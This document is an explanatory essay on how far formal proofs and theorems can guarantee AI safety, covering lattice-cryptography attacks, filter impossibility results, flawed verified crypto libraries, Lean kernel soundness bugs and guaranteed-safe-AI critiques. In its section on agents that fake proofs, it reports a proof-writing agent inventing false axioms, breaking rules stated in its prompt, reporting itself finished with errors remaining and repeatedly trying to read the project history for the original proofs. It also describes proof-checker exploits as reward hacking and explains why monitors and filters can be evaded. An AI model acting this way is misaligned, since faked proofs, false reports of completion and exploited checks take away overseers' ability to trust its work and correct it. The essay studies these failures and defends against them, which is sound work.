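Many theorems give no failure rate because they are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as some quantity grows without limit. A recent attack on lattice cryptography shows that an asymptotic result can mean little for a real system. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and several of NIST's newer standards rely on hard problems about them.

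In November 2026, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for some of these problems whose running time grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined what it meant for the standards. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest keys this way, and that older attacks take far less computation. The improvement appears as a quantity called the degree grows, but the two current standards fix the degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more components of that size.

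In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because making a mistake while rushing to replace keys was the greater risk. Both Ryan and CIRG acknowledged that researchers might improve the attack enough for it to matter.

Asymptotic security proofs can also make a system seem safer than they show it to be. One result about a random-number generator implied that it could safely output about log₂ log₂ n bits per step, where n is its public key. For a 768-bit key this comes to 9 bits, and some people concluded that outputting 9 bits was safe. Koblitz and Menezes put the same numbers into one of the exact bounds behind the result and found that it guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number. Since no running time is negative, the bound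 guaranteed nothing at that key size and output rate.

The theorem about repairing a proxy with human preferences is asymptotic too, since it shows only that the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. Suppose the shortfall after N rounds is at most C/√N. Guaranteeing a shortfall of no more than 0.01 then takes 10,000 rounds if C is 1, but ten billion if C is 1,000. The theorem is consistent with both cases, so a developer needs to know C to learn anything from it about a particular model.

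### Which assumptions a developer can test

The theorems about reward hacking depend on assumptions that differ greatly in how and when anyone could check them. The table sorts nine of these assumptions.

| When a developer can test it | Assumption | Best available test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | People answer the small questions at the end of a debate correctly | Give them questions with known answers | Debaters may find questions on which people share a bias |
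| Before training | In myopic training, approval ignores later results | Inspect how the overseer calculates approval | Someone may later automate approval by checking results |
| Before training | A world model's prediction errors stay below a limit | Compare predictions with real outcomes | The largest error may be in a rare situation |
| Only during training or use | The trained policy stays within a set distance of the base policy | Estimate both policies' visit counts from their runs | The estimate may be poor, and new users bring new situations |
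| Only during training or use | A debater's argument is stable | Calculate how far errors in the subclaims can move the conclusion | Pieces of evidence that look independent may share a flaw |
| Only during training or use | Training has reached an equilibrium | Freeze one debater and train the other further | The second debater may never try its best strategy |
| Not without the true reward | The proxy has correlation r with the true reward | Label a sample of the base policy's behaviour | The sample may contain no rare hacks |
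| Not without the true reward | Bad outputs have distinct good counterparts with similar scores (symmetric solutions) | Plant flaws in tasks with known good solutions | A model's own flaws may be harder to remove |
| Not without the true reward | At most q situations have corrupt rewards | Compare the rewards with independent measurements | One edit may corrupt many situations at once |

Some assumptions are in the middle group because what they describe does not exist earlier. Nobody can measure how far a trained policy is from the base policy before training has produced the trained policy, and each debate brings a new argument whose stability someone has to check.

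Better theorems could remove some assumptions from the last group, but any theorem that promises an improvement needs at least one of them. Suppose a theorem's assumptions did not connect the true reward with anything a developer can observe. They would still hold if the true reward were reversed, so that every good outcome counted as bad. The theorem would then promise an improvement under both rewards, which is impossible because a gain under one is a loss under the other.

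Weaker promises can avoid this. The theorem about myopic training is about a model's incentives, not the true return. A limit on the KL divergence caps the loss for any true reward on a fixed scale, but it cannot guarantee a gain.

When an assumption can't be tested, a developer can still calculate how wrong it would have to be for the promise to fail. With a χ² distance of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the lower bound on the true return is above zero only if r is greater than 0.6. The developer then has to defend the claim that r exceeds 0.6, which is easier to argue about than an exact value.

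### A proof that some filters cannot work

Researchers can also use cryptographic assumptions to show that a guarantee is unattainable. Many developers use a filter to reject harmful requests to a language model or harmful answers from it. The filter is usually a much smaller model. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a filter could be reliable if its designers can query the main model but cannot see inside it.

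Their first theorem concerns filters on requests. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a language model and a source of requests that lead it to harmful answers, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The theorem holds for any definition of "harmful" and doesn't require the model and the user to share a secret.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take at least a known amount of step-by-step computing to solve. The original puzzles use RSA-type numbers and fail if factoring is easy. Newer ones rely on a lattice problem, so the theorem doesn't depend on RSA alone.

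The theorem rules out a proof that a fast filter, designed without access to a model's internals, protects every possible model. It does not show that filters fail on every model, because Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof specifically to make the filter fail. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, suggesting that there will always be a way through any such defence. Ball and colleagues answer the objection that their model is artificial by pointing out that an outside party must be ready for any model it is given. This is a good argument when the outside party is a regulator who cannot inspect the model, but a developer knows much more about its own model.

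The result also does not rule out filters that use about as much computing as the model, methods that examine the model's internals, or imperfect filters that stop most harmful requests. How much computing is enough remains unclear, because this theorem is asymptotic as well. If the model takes t steps, the theorem typically covers filters limited to t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. With a trillion steps and an ε of 0.5, the limit is a million steps. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing power may be well outside the theorem. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

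Their second theorem covers filters on answers, and it holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model. For any model, they construct another model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can separate the new model's harmful answers from the original's harmless ones. The measure represents long-term consequences in the world, which can take far more computing to work out than either the model or the filter has. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. A monitor can therefore still catch a coding agent that deletes its tests, but it may miss a harmful business plan or program whose damage appears only years later.

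A developer who relies on a monitor that uses little compute to catch reward hacking therefore needs evidence about the particular model and hacks, because no proof could cover every model. NIST has announced a related proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive attack, and concludes that developers should keep monitoring and updating their defences after release.

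## Checking the proof and the code it is about

In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for OAEP, a way of preparing a message for encryption with RSA. Cryptographers relied on the proof for seven years before Victor Shoup found a gap in it. He showed that it failed against an attacker who can get the key's owner to decrypt other messages, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. Even if a theorem has a good model, plausible assumptions and useful numbers, somebody still has to check that its proof is right and that the software does what the theorem describes.

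### Errors in hand-written proofs

Koblitz and Menezes list ten flawed security proofs for schemes of practical importance, including OAEP. Seven of the ten appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. The table shows three of them, along with OCB2, which Koblitz and Menezes mention separately.

| Scheme | Purpose | Proof | Flaw or attack found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
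| OAEP | Public-key encryption | 1994 | 2001 | New proof for use with RSA, with a looser bound |
| CBC-MAC | Tags that reveal tampering | 2005 | 2016 | Corrected proof with a looser bound |
| XLS | Encrypting messages of awkward lengths | 2007 | 2014 | Completely insecure and withdrawn |
| OCB2 | Encryption that also reveals tampering | 2004 | 2018 | Practical attacks, nine years after it became an ISO standard |

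The flaw can be as small as an unstated condition. One proof concerned a shortcut for checking many RSA signatures at once. In a simple version of RSA, a signature s on a message M is valid if s³ equals the message's hash, h(M), in RSA's modular arithmetic. To check a batch, the receiver multiplies the signatures together, cubes the product and compares the result with the product of the hashes.

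The proof assumed that the messages were all different, but the definition of security did not require this. An attacker can therefore add an unsigned message M′ three times, each time with the signature 1, and multiply one genuine signature by h(M′). Cubing the product of the signatures then gives an extra factor of h(M′)³, and the three copies of M′ contribute the same factor to the product of the hashes, so the batch passes.

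Koblitz and Menezes blame the way cryptographers publish. Authors rush to meet conference deadlines and put most proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. When someone finds an error in a proof, Koblitz and Menezes advise assuming that a real attack exists until somebody shows otherwise.

Theorems about training have had errors too. Those about finite policy sets and about prover-estimator debate both needed corrections, though both hold in revised form.

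### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking proofs. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a core component called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms. A working kernel would have rejected the proof about batches of signatures at the step that needed the messages to be different.

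But a machine can check a proof of the wrong thing. At Crypto 2006, researchers announced that software had essentially reconstructed the security proof for the signature scheme FDH. Koblitz compared the two proofs and found that the software's version contained no reduction. The software's proof formalised an intuitive argument that most theorists would have called merely heuristic.

A theorem about a program usually states that the program matches a specification for every possible input. The theorem covers only part of the software, and the verification boundary separates code with machine-checked proofs from code that people trust without them. For example, lean-zip, a program that handles ZIP files, has proofs for its compression and decompression. *Who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes a 156-byte ZIP file that crashes lean-zip because it lists the size of its contents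 as several exabytes. Nobody had verified the part of the program that reads the listed size.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

The boundary between verified and unverified code is hard to see from outside, even in libraries built by specialists. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examined libcrux, the encryption library from Bhargavan's company Cryspen, and a related library, hpke-rs. It reported thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. Some sources refer to CE Labs, a spin-off that took on Cryspen's cryptographic engineering in June 2026 (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026).

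One of the nine made libcrux produce wrong results on some platforms, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in hpke-rs, where a 32-bit counter supplied a number that must never repeat under the same key. After about 4.3 billion messages, or about 50 days at 1,000 messages a second, the counter silently returned to zero. With one of the supported ciphers, a repeat lets an attacker forge messages, and with another it can reveal message contents.

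Three of the four errors inside the boundary concern ML-KEM, a NIST standard for agreeing on secret keys, designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM saves space by compressing each number between 0 and 3,328 into d bits, and the receiver scales it back up. A compressed value y becomes 3,329y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program should add half the divisor, 2^(d−1), to 3,329y before dividing by 2^d and dropping the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, which is about half of 3,329 and belongs in the compression formula. With d = 4, it decompressed 0 to 104 instead of 0, and 1 to 312 instead of 208.

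*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, a post from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, says that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input. This is true at four of ML-KEM's five compression settings. At the fifth, where d is 11, the specification adds 640 too much before dividing by 2,048, so it still matches the standard on about 69% of inputs.

The second error left out a conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial, so the specification added numbers from one form to numbers from the other. The third was a lemma, an intermediate step in a proof, stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. Somebody had apparently copied it from a similar lemma about 1-bit numbers without changing the limit. The fourth error, in the specification for the signature standard ML-DSA, made multiplication give wrong results.

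The running ML-KEM code contained none of the specification's three errors. A correct program cannot match a wrong specification, so the checker could never have accepted a complete proof that the two matched. It reported no error because the build settings made it accept the relevant file without checking it. By default, the build also skipped a list of slow modules that included the file with the false lemma, and Symbolic Software found no automated test that turned full checking on. The project's status page still marked that file "yes" for correctness.

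Kobeissi sorts the vulnerabilities into five types of failure. The table follows the summary in Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The model of a processor's instructions differs from the real processor | Bytes in a different order on some platforms |
| Code that calls the verified parts omits a check | No test for unsafe public keys during a key exchange |
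| The specification omits a rule that users need | More than one valid signature for the same message |
| Code that connects verified parts contains a mistake | A signature check that examines the wrong data |
| The specification or the proof is wrong | The wrong constant in ML-KEM |

### The developers' reply and Amazon's practice

Bhargavan replied in February 2026, a week after the first disclosures, that bugs in verified projects mostly appear in the unverified parts. He cited HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source, which are translated into 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and another 1,800 lines of unverified C. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unverified C. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software responded by citing the three errors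 in ML-KEM.

Bhargavan's statement was true in a narrow sense, because the errors were in the specification and a proof rather than in the running code. But that would not have helped a developer who took the "yes" on the status page to mean that a checker had accepted the proof. Bhargavan also wrote that every change has to pass verification again before it enters the library. This could also be true despite the errors, since a module passes automatically if the build skips it.

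Symbolic Software (2026) also objected that Cryspen had fixed the wrong-results bug in late 2025 without publicly disclosing it. In March, Bhargavan conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* reports. According to the same blog, which sides strongly with Kobeissi, a checker actually runs on the proofs for 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code. Symbolic Software (2026) ran its own 78 ML-KEM tests on a newer, repaired version of libcrux, which passed 54, failed none and skipped 24.

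Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon manages them better by stating which parts have proofs and running the proofs automatically on every change. Amazon Web Services (2026) lists 191 proofs that the C code of its ML-KEM library uses memory and data types safely. Another 36 proofs cover the assembly code and also show that it calculates the right results in constant time. Kostic (2026) adds in *AWS-LC* that the C proofs cover correct results "in some cases", so much of the C code could still calculate a wrong answer without contradicting any proof.

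A programmer could also exploit a verification boundary on purpose. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) studied hax, the tool that translates libcrux's code into a form the checker can read, and wrote five examples of insecure code by hand. Each one compiles and passes its functional tests, and hax translates it without a warning. A coding agent rewarded for verified programs might find the same gaps by chance.

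### Verifying Microsoft's library

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that took more precautions against wrong specifications. The team verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, including ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. Engineers had ported this code from C to Rust, and Microsoft had already deployed it. During verification, the team found minor flaws.

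Two tools translate the Rust code into the language of Lean, a widely used proof assistant. AI agents then write proofs that the translated code matches the specification, and Lean's kernel checks them. The project needed 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust. Early in the project, one component of ML-KEM took about six months. By September 2026, an agent could write the specification, code and proof for another algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review.

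People have to read the specification, but not the agents' proofs or the lemmas they invent, because the kernel checks those. Ho and colleagues wrote the specification to follow the official standard line by line, so a reviewer can compare the two. The specification also runs as a program, so they tested it on official examples. They also proved properties it should have, such as that decryption reverses encryption. Tests of this kind would almost certainly have exposed a specification that turned 0 into 104.

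Ho and colleagues still trust the Rust compiler, the translation tools, Lean's kernel and their own descriptions of processor instructions. Their theorems cover correct results and the absence of crashes, but not timing, which a compiler can change anyway.

A similar proof for a training method would show that the code follows the algorithm in the theorem. It could have revealed that the privacy software shuffles its data when the theorem requires independent samples. It would have helped less with the discriminator that was updated too few times to estimate a χ² distance. If the specification required only that the code update the discriminator ten times and then calculate the distance, the code could satisfy it exactly and still produce a useless estimate.

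### Bugs in the checker

A faulty kernel casts doubt on everything it has accepted. In July and August 2026, several people found ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of "False", a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used any one of these bugs to "prove" any theorem.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and a malicious one could trick the kernel. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. For proofs from people who might be dishonest, the developers recommend a tool called comparator, which runs the untrusted file in isolation and checks only the finished proof. The bug did not affect comparator.

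On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof had no marked gaps, and the kernel accepted it. It used a data type with a parameter that the type's contents never mention. When the kernel built an auxiliary version of this type, it dropped the parameter without checking the expression supplied for it, so the proof could hide an invalid expression there. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

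Lean has several independent kernels to guard against such bugs. In June, Lean's developers had argued that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda did check the place that the official kernel did not check, but a separate bug in the old version made it wrongly accept the expression hidden there. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because that part of it was a port of the official kernel's code.

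According to the developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. The postmortem concludes that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date. Lean's release notes of 28 July also say that nanoda doesn't have the kernel's bug, and urge users to install its latest version. But nanoda's own fix came only a week earlier, so until then even the newest versions of both checkers would have accepted the disproof.

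Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's release notes of 21 August describe the fixes.

| What went wrong | Which other checkers it affected |
|---|---|
| The kernel combined earlier answers about which expressions are equal, so its verdict depended on the order of the questions | Nanoda rejects both known exploits |
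| When the kernel could not determine an expression's type, it skipped a safety check instead of rejecting the expression | Nanoda accepted the false proof, but the developers believe lean4lean would not |
| A 32-bit counter of how many places use an object overflowed, which could corrupt memory on machines with at least 18 GB free | None that do without Lean's runtime software |

The third bug resembles the one in hpke-rs, where another 32-bit counter returned to zero. It also shows that a kernel can follow the right logical rules and still fail because of how it uses memory.

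A false proof can pass Lean's checks without a kernel bug. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, presents a very short "proof" that Lean marked as checked. The company found the trick while using GPT-5.6 to review code. For certain enormous inputs, a function that cuts up strings of text behaved differently when run than its mathematical definition required. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result as fact, so this difference was enough to produce a contradiction. Using Lean to list the proof's axioms would have shown that it depended on the compiler being correct. Ho and colleagues also rely on compiled proof steps of this kind and list them among their assumptions.

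Lean's September release notes say that Selsam's three bugs all need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. They pose little risk to a mathematician checking her own work, but more to a developer checking the work of an AI model, particularly if the model was trained to get proofs accepted.

### Agents that fake proofs

If a model is rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof, the checker's verdict is a proxy reward, and exploiting a kernel bug is reward hacking. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, worry that training against Lean could produce models skilled at deceiving both the kernel and the people who monitor them. They say it is unclear whether OpenAI found its Lean bugs deliberately or because a model had been hacking its reward.

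Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and fools experienced users for at least 48 hours. Max expects it to happen because training keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts will notice. An exploit has to pass through a narrow file format, and people can examine the file's contents in many ways. For instance, writing out Kumar's invalid data type as ordinary source code immediately produces an error. Such scrutiny is a good reason to trust a famous result that many people inspect, but a model may produce millions of proofs during training, and no expert will look at most of them.

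A model that can add its own axioms doesn't need a kernel bug to get past the proof checker. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, saw this happen while building CryptoProver, a system that uses a coding agent to write proofs about software. They started with curve25519-dalek, an encryption library used in Signal that already had a complete human-written proof. They replaced each proof with a placeholder that tells the checker to accept the claim for now, which left 1,178 claims for the agent to prove.

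After 451 rounds of work, which took 52 hours and cost $1,452, the agent reported completing 97.1% of the library. An audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had invented. Ten of these were false for some inputs, and the other was true but unproved. In the most extreme case, the agent assumed that any string of bytes is the correct compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked on their own but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

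The agent had three rules. Software enforced the first, which forbade changes to the specification being proved, and that rule held in all 451 rounds. The other two, against inventing axioms and against breaking other modules, appeared only in the prompt, and the agent broke both. Sun and colleagues conclude that "rules without gates are only suggestions", where a gate is an automatic check. One campaign is thin evidence for such a general claim, and the agent may never have tried to change the specification, though the first rule did not depend on the agent choosing to obey it.

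All the fabrications that Sun and colleagues traced came from long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own earlier work. With a fresh start, the same model found and proved correct versions of all 11 properties for $45, so the false proofs were not due to a lack of ability.

The next version of CryptoProver had eight gates:

| Gate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Placeholder count | The round has removed at least one placeholder |
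| Axioms | The agent has added no new axiom |
| Specification | The claim being proved is identical to the original, byte for byte |
| Other modules | Every file the agent edited still passes the checker |
| Tools | The checker's settings and the gates themselves are unchanged |
| Old proofs | The agent has not read source code from the project's version history |
| Frozen files | The agent has not edited the trusted library or other protected files |
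| Shortcuts | The agent has added no command that makes the checker accept a claim without proof |

The gates overlap because some are easy to get around on their own. The axiom gate checks only for new names, so the agent could have rewritten an existing axiom without triggering it. The gate for frozen files prevents that. The system compares the agent's axioms and specification with a copy that the agent cannot reach, and it ignores the agent's own claims of success.

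In the final run, people supplied the code, its guarantees to users, and a trusted library of definitions and basic facts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote everything else needed for the proof. It finished in 11.4 hours at a cost of $467, and a separate run of the checker verified 2,031 items without an error. The finished proof relied on 48 axioms, all in the trusted library from the start. During the run, the model corrected one of its intermediate claims after the checker confirmed a counterexample.

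The same model did worse with an ordinary coding setup and no gates. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported that it was finished, but seven errors remained. It had also tried 38 times to look through the project's history, where the original proofs might have been, but the researchers had cut off its network access. The ordinary setup also lacked CryptoProver's other tools, so this comparison does not show how much the gates contributed.

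Curve25519-dalek's original developers reported a five-month effort by three people, but they also did much of the preparation that CryptoProver was given. Sun and colleagues tuned the gates on this same library, and they acknowledge that the gates cover only the kinds of cheating they thought of. For instance, an agent that found a bug in the checker could pass all eight gates.

### What people still have to read

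Someone who receives a checked proof can skip the proof itself but should first read the theorem's statement. Suppose somebody formalises the small theorem about a coding agent, which says that any policy that special-cases at most one test in twenty has a true return of at least 8.55. By mistake, they also require the policy to special-case at least one test in ten. No policy meets both conditions, so the kernel will accept the theorem, and would still accept it if 8.55 were replaced by a million. Rute (2025) warns that inconsistent conditions placed before a theorem can make a Lean proof look convincing. One defence is to also ask for a proof that at least one realistic policy satisfies all the conditions.

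Rute's rule of thumb is that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The rule suits an axiom first introduced in the proof that needs it, but it is too harsh on a library like CryptoProver's, whose 48 axioms were there before the agent began and can be reviewed once for many proofs. For a theorem about reward hacking, a reader should look for an axiom that assumes the difficult part, such as "the grader detects every special case".

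According to Red Sky Alliance, Kobeissi proposes auditing the boundary with only a text editor and standard command-line tools. The auditor searches the code and build files for anything the checker skips, compares the specification with the published standard, confirms that the proofs reach the checker, and compares public claims with what the build does. In a training system, the search would have to include the scoring script, the code that estimates distances between policies, and the software that loads the data. These may have no published standard, so the auditor would compare them with the theorem instead.

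Bugs in the checker matter for as long as anyone relies on the proof. A proof accepted in June 2026 was checked by a version of Lean's kernel with at least five bugs that Lean's developers have since fixed. A developer who keeps the proof in its exported form can recheck it after each fix, and can also check it with a second kernel that shares as little code as possible with the first.

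## Stating the promise, and the dispute over its worth

Once a developer has examined a theorem's model, assumptions, numbers and proof, someone has to write down what the theorem still guarantees. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists what matters when a safety case relies on formal verification: sound proofs, dependable tools, a model that matches the system as built, assumptions a reader can trace, and coverage of the critical properties. A statement covering all of these can fit on one page. The example below is invented, including the company and every figure.

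### A worked statement

The company trains a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the code, works in a sealed container and submits a patch. It earns a reward of 1 if the patch passes every unit test (an automatic check of one small part of a program) and 0 otherwise. The base policy is an earlier model that imitates patches the company's engineers accepted. The company worries about false passes, meaning patches that pass every test without fixing the bug.

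A limit on the χ² distance from the base policy also limits how common false passes can become. Here the distance compares how likely the two policies are to produce each complete run. Let p be the base policy's share of false passes and q the trained agent's. If the developers sort all runs into two groups, false passes and everything else, the distance between the policies on these groups is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)). Merging runs into groups can never increase the distance, so

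q ≤ p + √(χ² × p(1 − p))

With p at 1.5% and χ² at 0.04, q is at most 3.9%. The company's statement rounds this up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | The share of runs that end in a false pass is at most 4%, averaged over tasks |
| Policies covered | Every policy within a χ² distance of 0.04 of the base policy, however training found it |
| Tasks covered | Bug reports about the company's own Python code, in the same mix as in early 2026 |
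| Assumption 1 | The base policy's share of false passes is at most 1.5%. Evidence: two engineers reviewed 2,000 runs and found 20, which supports this limit at 95% confidence |
| Assumption 2 | The trained agent is within the distance limit. Evidence: an estimate of 0.03 from 20,000 runs |
| Assumption 3 | Both policies work in the same environment, and every run starts afresh. Evidence: the company wipes each container, but nobody has checked the shared download cache |
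| Paths left out | Damage outside the patch, new security holes in a patch that does fix the bug, and mistakes that both reviewers would miss |
| Planned use | 500,000 runs a year, so an expected 20,000 false passes at most |
| Proof | Lean's kernel and a second checker accepted it, and an outside mathematician read the theorem's statement. The code that estimates the distance has tests but no proof |
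| What would void it | A new base policy, new tools or network access, another kind of task, or choosing the best of several patches. New weights void it until the developers estimate the distance again |

These entries support a modest claim of progress. The base policy passes all the tests in 60% of runs, and the trained agent passes them in 68%. At most 4% of the agent's runs are false passes, so at least 64% fix the bug and pass the tests. The base policy does both in at most 60% of runs.

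The second assumption would be hard to meet in practice. If a run has 1,000 steps that contribute equally, each step can have a χ² of only about 0.00004. With a total χ² of 4, the limit on false passes would be 26%, and with a χ² of 100 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

The estimate could also miss a rare behaviour. For each run sampled from the trained agent, the developers divide the agent's probability of producing it by the base policy's. They then average these ratios and subtract 1. Suppose the agent uses a trick once in 10,000 runs and the base policy uses it once in ten million. That trick alone adds 0.1 to χ² and breaks the limit, but there is a 14% chance that none of the 20,000 sampled runs contains it. The agent would use the trick about 50 times a year. Fifty more false passes add little to 20,000, but the statement doesn't limit the harm from any one of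 them.

### The press release

A press office might reduce the page to one sentence. The theorem does not support the words in italics.

> Our coding agent is *mathematically guaranteed never* to *cheat*, so *every* fix is *safe* to ship.

| Word | What the statement gives instead |
|---|---|
| Mathematically | A mathematical deduction from three assumptions, two of them based on samples and one partly unchecked |
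| Guaranteed | A limit that lapses if the tasks, tools or base policy change |
| Never | Up to 20,000 false passes a year |
| Cheat | One kind of cheating, and only if a reviewer would recognise it |
| Every | An average over tasks, with no promise about any particular patch |
| Safe | Nothing, since the theorem contains no measure of harm |

An accurate statement of the promise is longer and less exciting: "On bug reports like those we sampled in early 2026, at most 4% of this agent's patches should pass our tests without fixing the bug, if three published assumptions hold."

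Real announcements lose qualifications in the same way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, repeats this accurately in the summary, but according to the headline, the proofs "verify" the libraries. A library with such proofs could still return wrong answers, as could much of Amazon's C code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and doesn't find the phrase reassuring.

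### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees far more ambitious than a limit on false passes. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controlled artificial general intelligence, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One checker for a large library of mathematics is 300 lines long.

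People could accept software from an AI they do not trust if each program came with a proof that it meets a specification people have approved. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only such programs, and DNA synthesis machines that operate only with a proof of safety. They expect that these programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A model that had learned to hack its reward could still write these programs, but a hack that violated the specification would fail the proof check.

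Proofs are also valuable for long arguments. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes a 2005 message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that, in a consistent logical system, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. An informal argument with 10,000 independent steps, each with a 99.99% chance of being right, has only a 37% chance of being right as a whole. MIRI nonetheless avoids the phrase "provably Friendly", because a specification can leave out something people care about.

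*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general design with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the coding agent, the world model would predict what a patch does to the company's systems, and the specification might forbid any loss of customer data. The verifier could then check each patch before anyone installed it.

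The result can be a proof of perfect safety, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes correct with enough computing. But the world model has to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and where it is uncertain, it should overestimate the range of possible outcomes.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its protections within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This improvement is good evidence for theory in general but weaker evidence for proofs about AI, because an AI system, unlike a bridge, may search for weaknesses its designers overlooked.

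### Moving the problem into the world model

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is one of the two main critiques that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers. Dickson argues that any proof will be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, engineers had a guarantee that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. A proof about a physical system would also need detailed data about the system's starting conditions, and somebody would have to show that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

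The other critique is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on random inputs, and likes formal verification but thinks its advocates often overclaim. A model with even a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to prove anything useful about it. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model and a specification don't solve this problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort listing possible threats and examining each one directly.

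Both critics single out the DNA synthesis machine. Nobody knows what much of human RNA does, so Hatfield-Dodds compares demanding a safety proof for a piece of DNA to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The published reply accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but denies that the model has to be exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For DNA, the reply proposes checking every protein a virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells. If none of the pairs could let the virus in, it cannot infect a person. Because the model is cautious, the check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

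This answers the demand for an exact simulation of the body, but it also narrows the promise. "This virus cannot enter human cells" is a weaker claim than "this DNA is safe for humans", because a strand of DNA might instead code for a toxin. The cautious model is easier to build partly because the specification covers less.

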